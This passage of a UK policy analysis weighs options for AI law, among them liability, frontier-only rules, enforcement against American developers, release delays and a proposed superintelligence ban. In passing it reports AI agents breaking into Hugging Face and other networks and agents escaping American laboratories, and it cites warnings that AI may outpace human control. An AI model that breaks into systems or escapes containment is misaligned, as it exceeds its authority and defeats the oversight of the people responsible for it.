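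| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Models above 10²⁵ operations, or designated by the Commission | The same, plus testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports | The same | The same | None |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Makers of products and components, including software, marketed after 9 December 2026 | To pay for harm from defects | National courts | None | Yes, without proof of fault, for injury, private property and private data |
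| California SB 53 | Models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties need revenue above $500 million | Safety framework, model reports, incident reports within 15 days | Attorney General | $1 million per violation | No new right |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Same thresholds | Similar, with incident reports within 72 hours and ownership statements | Attorney General and a new state office | $1 million, then $3 million | No new right |
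| Illinois, from 1 January 2027 | Same thresholds | Similar, with a framework and yearly audits from 2028 | Attorney General and the emergency management agency | $1 million, then $3 million | No new right |

### Attempts to protect developers

Some American legislators have tried to reduce developers' liability instead. California's Senate Bill 813 began as a safe harbour like the one Dean Ball proposed. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) describes a scheme in which a private body, designated by the Attorney General, could certify a model and so protect its developer from civil claims. Governor Newsom approved a very different version on 9 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The bill's author describes the new law as a voluntary system of independent assessments, with rules on the assessors' expertise and independence,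 and his summary does not mention immunity (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, was more favourable to developers. It would have exempted a developer from liability for critical harms that it had not caused intentionally or recklessly, as long as it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer could also have met the publication condition by agreeing to follow the EU's safety rules. A careless developer that met this condition would have been immune, so the victims of a catastrophe would have had a weaker claim than the boiler customer has today. The law that Illinois enacted in July preserves existing rights to sue.

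Since January 2026, California has also barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to *New Laws 2026*, a summary of the state's new legislation. Claimants must still prove the rest of their case. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers feared that English courts might accept this defence, while the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks it will usually fail. A UK bill could remove the doubt with a single clause, without creating a regulator or setting a computing threshold, and the clause would apply to retailers as well as developers.

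## Should a bill single out frontier models?

The EU and the three American states have special rules for the most capable models, but British politicians still disagree about whether to have any. The business committee wants a law aimed at a few frontier developers, while the human rights committee wants one for every sector. Ministers want no AI bill for now, and more than 70 MPs and peers have backed a ban on superintelligence. Much of the disagreement is about which harms Parliament should deal with first and how far a British law could bind American companies.

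### Why start with a few companies?

A law limited to frontier models would be cheaper to run than a broader one. The Tony Blair Institute, which gave Labour's planned bill conditional support in a 2024 paper, argued that rich developers can most easily afford to comply and that the government lacks the resources to regulate such a widespread technology in full. AISI's hundred or so specialists could get to know every leading developer, but not every employer that screens job applicants with software.

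Compensation works badly for the worst harms. A court can value the boiler customer's burns, and the retailer or its insurer can usually pay. If a model helped someone release a virus, the damages could exceed everything the developer owned, and many of the victims would be dead. A regulator that can act before such harm occurs would do more good than a right to sue.

Deployers cannot prevent some of these harms. There was no deployer when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. If a criminal uses a model to plan an attack, the criminal is the deployer and will not carry out a risk assessment. But the retailer in the boiler case could have sent every gas question to an engineer.

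In 2024 the Tony Blair Institute's group thought frontier systems posed limited cyber and biological risks, and it based its case for a bill mainly on uncertainty about later models. Since then a model has broken into AISI's hardest simulated network on all 12 attempts, and agents have broken into real networks, so supporters of a narrow law no longer have to rely on forecasts.

Some developers also want a frontier law. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed more than testing and auditing in his November essay. Companies would have to assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally, and evaluators would have access similar to an employee's. Amodei also suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Only a frontier law could include that rule,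 since it concerns what a company does with a model before anyone else has it.

### What a narrow law would miss

A law that defines frontier models by computing power, as the EU's and California's do, starts to become outdated as soon as it passes. The research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above the EU's higher threshold by mid-2025, about two years after the first, GPT-4, appeared. Each year developers can also train more capable models with the same amount of computation, and they can train a small model on a large one's answers, which gives it much of the large model's skill. A fixed threshold therefore comes to cover many unremarkable models and miss some dangerous ones.

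The Tony Blair Institute paper proposes leaving thresholds to regulations, which ministers can update. That keeps the list short, but it could also release models that are still dangerous. Suppose Kestrel, the imaginary model from the business committee's plan, can explain how to grow a dangerous virus. If ministers raise the threshold to follow the frontier, Kestrel drops out of the law after two years, although the virus is as deadly as before. The danger depends on what a model can do and how well the public can defend itself, not on how it ranks among its rivals. A bill should let a model leave the scheme only when the regulator finds that it no longer adds much to the risk.

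The larger objection is that a bill limited to frontier models would not help most people whom AI harms today. An ordinary model can harm the boiler customer, the rejected job applicant and the teenager with a companion chatbot. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, describes legislators as caught between preventing a future catastrophe and dealing with present harm. The human rights committee and Lord Holmes start from present harm, so their proposals cover the companies that use models as well as those that train them.

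Recent experience suggests that broad laws arrive late. Kyle's "comprehensive" bill of 2025 was expanded to cover copyright and never appeared, and the EU has postponed its rules on high-risk uses until December 2027. A narrow bill might pass sooner, but ministers might then consider AI dealt with and leave the other gaps for years. To prevent this, the Tony Blair Institute paper accepted a narrow bill only alongside more money for existing regulators and a timetable for closing the remaining gaps. It also argued that the name "AI bill" would mislead people about the law's scope, and suggested something like "frontier-AI safety bill" instead.

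A UK law on training models would cover almost no leading developers except Google DeepMind, whereas a law on supplying models to UK customers would cover all of them, at least in principle.

### What can Britain make an American company do?

Like Ofcom with overseas websites, a frontier regulator would have trouble collecting fines from American developers, because American courts do not generally enforce foreign fines. Many US states will, however, enforce a foreign court's award of compensation if the court had jurisdiction over the defendant and treated it fairly. If the boiler customer won £110,000 against the developer in London, she might therefore collect it in California more easily than a regulator could collect a £10 million fine. Supporters of a frontier bill seldom mention this practical reason to include liability in it.

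A UK regulator could enforce the law against the largest developers more easily than against an obscure web forum. OpenAI and Anthropic have offices in London, and thousands of British businesses pay them for access to their models. A court could in principle order some of those customers to pay the regulator what they owe the developer.

The remaining sanction is to shut the company out of the market. Companies change their products to stay in Britain when they lose little by it, as Meta did with the terms of its Muse agent and X did with Grok. But in February 2025 Apple withdrew its strongest cloud encryption from British users rather than meet the authorities' demand for a way around it. The US government objected to the demand, and in August the US director of national intelligence announced that Britain had dropped it, although newspapers later reported a narrower demand.

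Whether market access gives Britain enough leverage therefore depends on what the law requires. A few weeks of testing, or a copy of an incident report already written for California, costs a developer much less than its British sales are worth, but a six-month pause in training could cost it more. The EU can demand more than Britain because it has more than six times as many people. This leverage would not help if the US government told a company to refuse, as it did over AISI's testing in September.

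Exclusion would also hurt the people the law was meant to protect. Smith noted that somebody had just used OpenAI's tools to find a vulnerability in PHP, a programming language that experts think runs about 70% of websites. If British security teams lost tools like these, attackers in other countries would still have them. So a regulator could credibly threaten to suspend one dangerous model, but would find it hard to threaten a developer's whole business.

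Britain can also offer developers expert testing of their models. AISI's American counterpart receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press. Developers that want such testing have a reason to cooperate, and Narayan relied on this incentive when he defended the voluntary system.

### Waiting, and the copyright argument

Ministers' first argument for waiting is that existing rules already apply to AI. Baroness Lloyd made this argument in 2025 when asked what powers the government was considering over superintelligent AI, though she also said that its possible development must be taken seriously despite much uncertainty. By September 2026 ministers were slightly less committed to waiting. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that they refused to support Sobel's ban but were exploring narrower measures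 on national security. The clause on AI agents in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill followed six weeks later.

Narayan went further at Labour's conference that autumn. He said Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law stood in the way. He said it was "currently illegal to develop a frontier large language model" based on the transformer, the design that most language models use. He was therefore not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

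Lawyers quoted by Breese disagreed. John Buyers, of the law firm CMS, said Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". A developer may train on its own material or on material it has a licence to use, so the obstacle is the cost of licensing enormous datasets. Copying without a licence can infringe copyright, but it is unlikely to be a crime, so the owners of the material would have to sue.

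Gregor Schmid, of Taylor Wessing, cited *Getty Images v Stability AI* as the closest English courts have come to deciding whether copying works to train a model infringes copyright. Getty, a picture agency, complained that Stability AI had copied its photographs to train an image generator. By the trial Getty accepted that there was no evidence of training in the UK and dropped that part of the claim, so the courts have never ruled on the question.

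Even if Narayan were right about the law, copyright would be an odd safety rule, because a model's legality would depend on how the developer got its training data rather than on how dangerous the model was. A developer that paid for every book and photograph could lawfully build a dangerous model. Copyright owners would decide whether to enforce the rule, and they would have no interest in safety risks such as a model escaping its test environment. The rule also does not affect models trained in America and sold in Britain, which are the ones British people use. Ministers would find it hard to present copyright as a safeguard, because in December 2024 the government consulted on an exception that would have let developers train on copyrighted works unless the owners objected.

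There are better arguments for waiting. The science of testing is young, so Parliament may write a bad method into law. Ministers also fear, as Reynolds said, that British customers would lose access to the newest models, a risk that can at least be measured.

### Do rules delay new models?

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, the 2026 study from the Centre for the Governance of AI that Smith cited, examined 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It compared each release with its US launch and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for any difference. It found that 11% of releases were delayed or withheld in the EU and 7% in the UK, or about 41 and 26 releases.

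The study tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases it identified to regulation. In nine, the main cause was something else, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for other languages. The main regulatory barrier was data protection law, especially its rules on training with personal data. Image, audio and live video features faced more trouble than text. Britain and the EU have similar data protection laws, but the researchers thought European regulators enforced theirs more aggressively and were slower to explain how the law applied.

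The 7% figure makes the delays look more serious for British users than they were. Britain never had to wait for the model ranked highest at the time on Epoch AI's capabilities index. The EU waited for such a model once, when the web version of Claude 3 Opus arrived 71 days late, although developers there could use it through the API from the start. Meta was the least consistent company, delaying or withholding about 15% of its releases in the UK and 26% in the EU. Delays became rarer over time, and in the first five months of 2026 none of the four companies delayed or withheld a public release in either market.

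This only weakly supports Reynolds's fear. Britain had no frontier law in those eight years, so its 7% cannot show what effect one would have. The EU had duties for these models from August 2025, and the study found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any delay. But the Commission could not fine anyone until August 2026, after the data ended, and companies may take a rule more seriously once they can be fined for breaking it. A British testing duty would also require developers to hand over models before release, which the EU does not, and testing takes time.

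The method has limits too. A company may blame a regulator for delaying a product that was not ready, and public statements do not always reveal the real reason. The headline figure counts a minor update the same as a major new model, and the study left out Chinese developers and xAI. John Lidiard, one of the researchers, told Euronews (2026) that policymakers should treat delays as one factor when they design AI rules.

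A bill could limit the delay by giving AISI a deadline. If the institute had not raised a serious concern within, say, 30 days, the developer could release the model. Similarly, under EU merger law, a merger goes ahead if officials miss their deadline. A deadline would not help with American national security policy, which the researchers suspected was now the greater barrier. They noted that US export controls had made Anthropic withdraw its Fable and Mythos models. British customers lost access without Parliament having passed any law.

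### The bill to ban superintelligence

Some parliamentarians think nobody should build the models that even a strict frontier law would regulate. Their concern has support within the industry. Evan Hubinger, who works on aligning Anthropic's models with human interests, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. A 30-day test would not be enough for someone who believes that figure.

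The campaign group ControlAI has organised most of the parliamentary pressure. Fortune (2026) reported that by July 2026 more than 125 lawmakers supported its call to recognise superintelligence as a threat to national and global security. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath thanked the group for its help when he asked ministers in January 2026 about an international moratorium (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 29th January 2026*, 2026). A month earlier, a contributed LabourList article, *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), argued that the AI bill Labour promised should outlaw the pursuit of superintelligence. According to Stan, 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, signed the letter urging Burnham to support a ban.

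ControlAI's published draft of the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines an artificial superintelligence as a system that can seriously damage the UK's security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The text Sobel presented on 8 September may differ in places from this draft.

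This definition will not go out of date, because it contains no computing threshold. But like the human rights committee's ban, it needs an earlier trigger, which the draft supplies through rules about "precursors":

- **Resources.** Ministers would have to monitor computing power, and the companies that supply it could have to record who uses it and for what.
- **Skills.** Developers would have to take precautions against improving a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, manipulate people, acquire money or develop dangerous technology without meaningful human direction.
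- **Accelerants.** It would be an offence to pursue AI that carries out AI research with "material autonomy".

Anyone who intentionally worked towards a superintelligence, or recklessly disregarded the risk of creating one, could go to prison for life. A company could face a fine of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and the court would normally order the destruction of the model. Inspectors could enter offices and test systems. Ministers could order a developer to stop work for up to six months, and could renew the order, even if the developer had broken no rule.

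The rules on skills would cause the most trouble in practice. An AI trained to find weaknesses in hospital software so that engineers can fix them learns much of what an attacker needs. Under the draft, work designed to materially improve such an AI's ability to break into systems on its own could count as helping to develop superintelligence, and the developer could not use the work's benefits as a defence. The draft also binds the Crown, so a government laboratory would have the same problem. Parliament could exempt licensed defensive work, but would then have to check that the work stayed defensive.

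The rule on automated research is easier to defend but also easier to evade. It would apply only if the AI set or shaped the research agenda and nobody had approved its plans before each important stage. A laboratory could avoid the rule by having an engineer approve plans they had not understood. The test should be whether the person could really change the outcome, as it should be for managers who approve a recruitment tool's rejections with little scrutiny.

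The draft also does not address compensation. It covers only activities that take place in the UK, so a company that did all its work in California would commit no offence under it. It would not have covered the agents that escaped from American laboratories in the summer. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* calls the domestic ban "a first step toward an international agreement", and the draft would oblige the Home Secretary to seek a treaty and hold a ministerial meeting on the subject every six months. Sobel has also argued for international action, asking the government to put superintelligence on the G20 agenda.

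Some people who worry about the same dangers oppose a ban. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, asked for a treaty on the safe development of superintelligence, "not a ban on innovation or scientific endeavour", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Amodei thinks stopping development is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and the world would lose its benefits. The concern about authoritarian states applies to a ban in one country, but it is a much weaker objection to a treaty that China had signed and inspectors could verify. Nobody has yet shown how to verify such a treaty.

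The Commons scheduled the bill for second reading on Friday 13 November, but it is unclear whether MPs reached it. Sobel introduced it under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbencher a short speech but no guaranteed time later. Bills of this kind wait behind others on a Friday, and once time runs out a single MP can block one by calling "object". In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a similar ban, which would also halt AI development more generally until the country had safety rules, according to Mondaq (2026).

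### What polls can tell ministers

Campaigners for strict rules say the public agrees with them. In January 2025 YouGov asked 2,344 British adults about AI on behalf of ControlAI, and Time magazine published the results. Of those polled, 87% supported a law making developers prove their systems are safe before release, and 60% favoured outlawing AI "smarter than humans". ControlAI was campaigning for such laws. YouGov is a reputable pollster, but the client chooses the subjects, and few people will say they oppose proof of safety.

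In a late 2024 survey for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 72% of 3,513 UK residents chose laws and regulation from a list of things that might make them more comfortable with AI, compared with 62% two years earlier. This is good evidence of general support for rules, but it does not show which rules people want, because someone thinking of decisions about welfare benefits and someone thinking of bioweapons would choose the same option.

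Neither survey asked what people would give up in return for regulation. Ministers would learn more from asking whether people would accept getting new models two months late in return for compulsory testing, or whether they would rather Parliament began with recruitment software than with frontier models. Both surveys also took place before AI agents started breaking into other organisations' computers. Burnham told MPs that it was "unbelievable" how quickly AI had grown as an issue since he became Prime Minister in July.

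### Burnham's plan and the order of events

Burnham gave the fullest statement of his government's position to the Liaison Committee on 30 November. The day before, AISI's directors, De Zoete and Burnikell (2026), had warned him in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that AI might improve faster than people's ability to control it, though they were highly uncertain about this. They added that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, current safety techniques had "significant limitations", and there was no reliable evidence that they would be adequate for much more capable systems.

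The letter weakens the case for waiting, since the government's own experts think there may be little time to act. It also weakens the case for relying on tests in a narrow law, because a model could pass every test AISI has and still be unsafe. The letter is most useful to supporters of a ban, though its uncertainty gives ministers a reason not to go that far.

Burnham wants the G20 to base its "Manchester Compact" on his four guardrails of human control, openness about risks, independent checks and protection from misuse. The 2027 G20 summit is on 27 and 28 November. 10 Downing Street says AISI will publish proposed standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami.

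At home, he set up the Cabinet committee on AI and confirmed that the Budget had provided £500 million for testing frontier AI and strengthening cyber defences. He promised an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill committing the government to review whether the new rules should cover its own services. That might eventually bring the Department for Work and Pensions into the scheme.

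The argument for agreeing internationally first is that the most powerful models come from other countries, and a British rule that their governments oppose will achieve little. Companies would also face one set of standards instead of many. But an international agreement needs US support, and Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The G20 also works by consensus, so one government could weaken the text until it required almost nothing.

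Even a successful summit would not bind companies, because the G20 issues political declarations. A developer would have no legal duty to report an incident until a country passed a law requiring it. The UK would need a statute whether or not the summit succeeded, and could prepare it during the talks. The business committee wants the legislation and the talks to proceed together. Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP who led a Commons debate on AI risks on 19 November, supports international standards but argues that regulation has already fallen behind, according to Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards*.

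Parliament has legislated ahead of international agreement before. In 2001 it banned human reproductive cloning with an Act a few lines long, and four years later the United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration. The ban was easy to enforce without American cooperation because anyone who broke it would have been working in a British clinic. It is therefore a better precedent for banning dangerous work in the UK than for regulating models made abroad.

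The strongest practical argument for starting now is the timetable. The summit is at the end of November, the next King's Speech is unlikely before late 2027, and a general election must be held by August 2029. If ministers wait until after the summit to start drafting, they will have about a year and a half to consult, pass a bill, set up a regulator and make the regulations, which is less time than has passed since Labour made its promise in 2024. They could instead pass the Act earlier and delay the start of its duties on developers, so that regulations could take account of whatever the G20 agrees. The Miami meeting will give them an early indication. If the US government rejects AISI's standards there, a compact is unlikely to bind the companies that matter most, and ministers will have less reason to wait for one before passing a bill.
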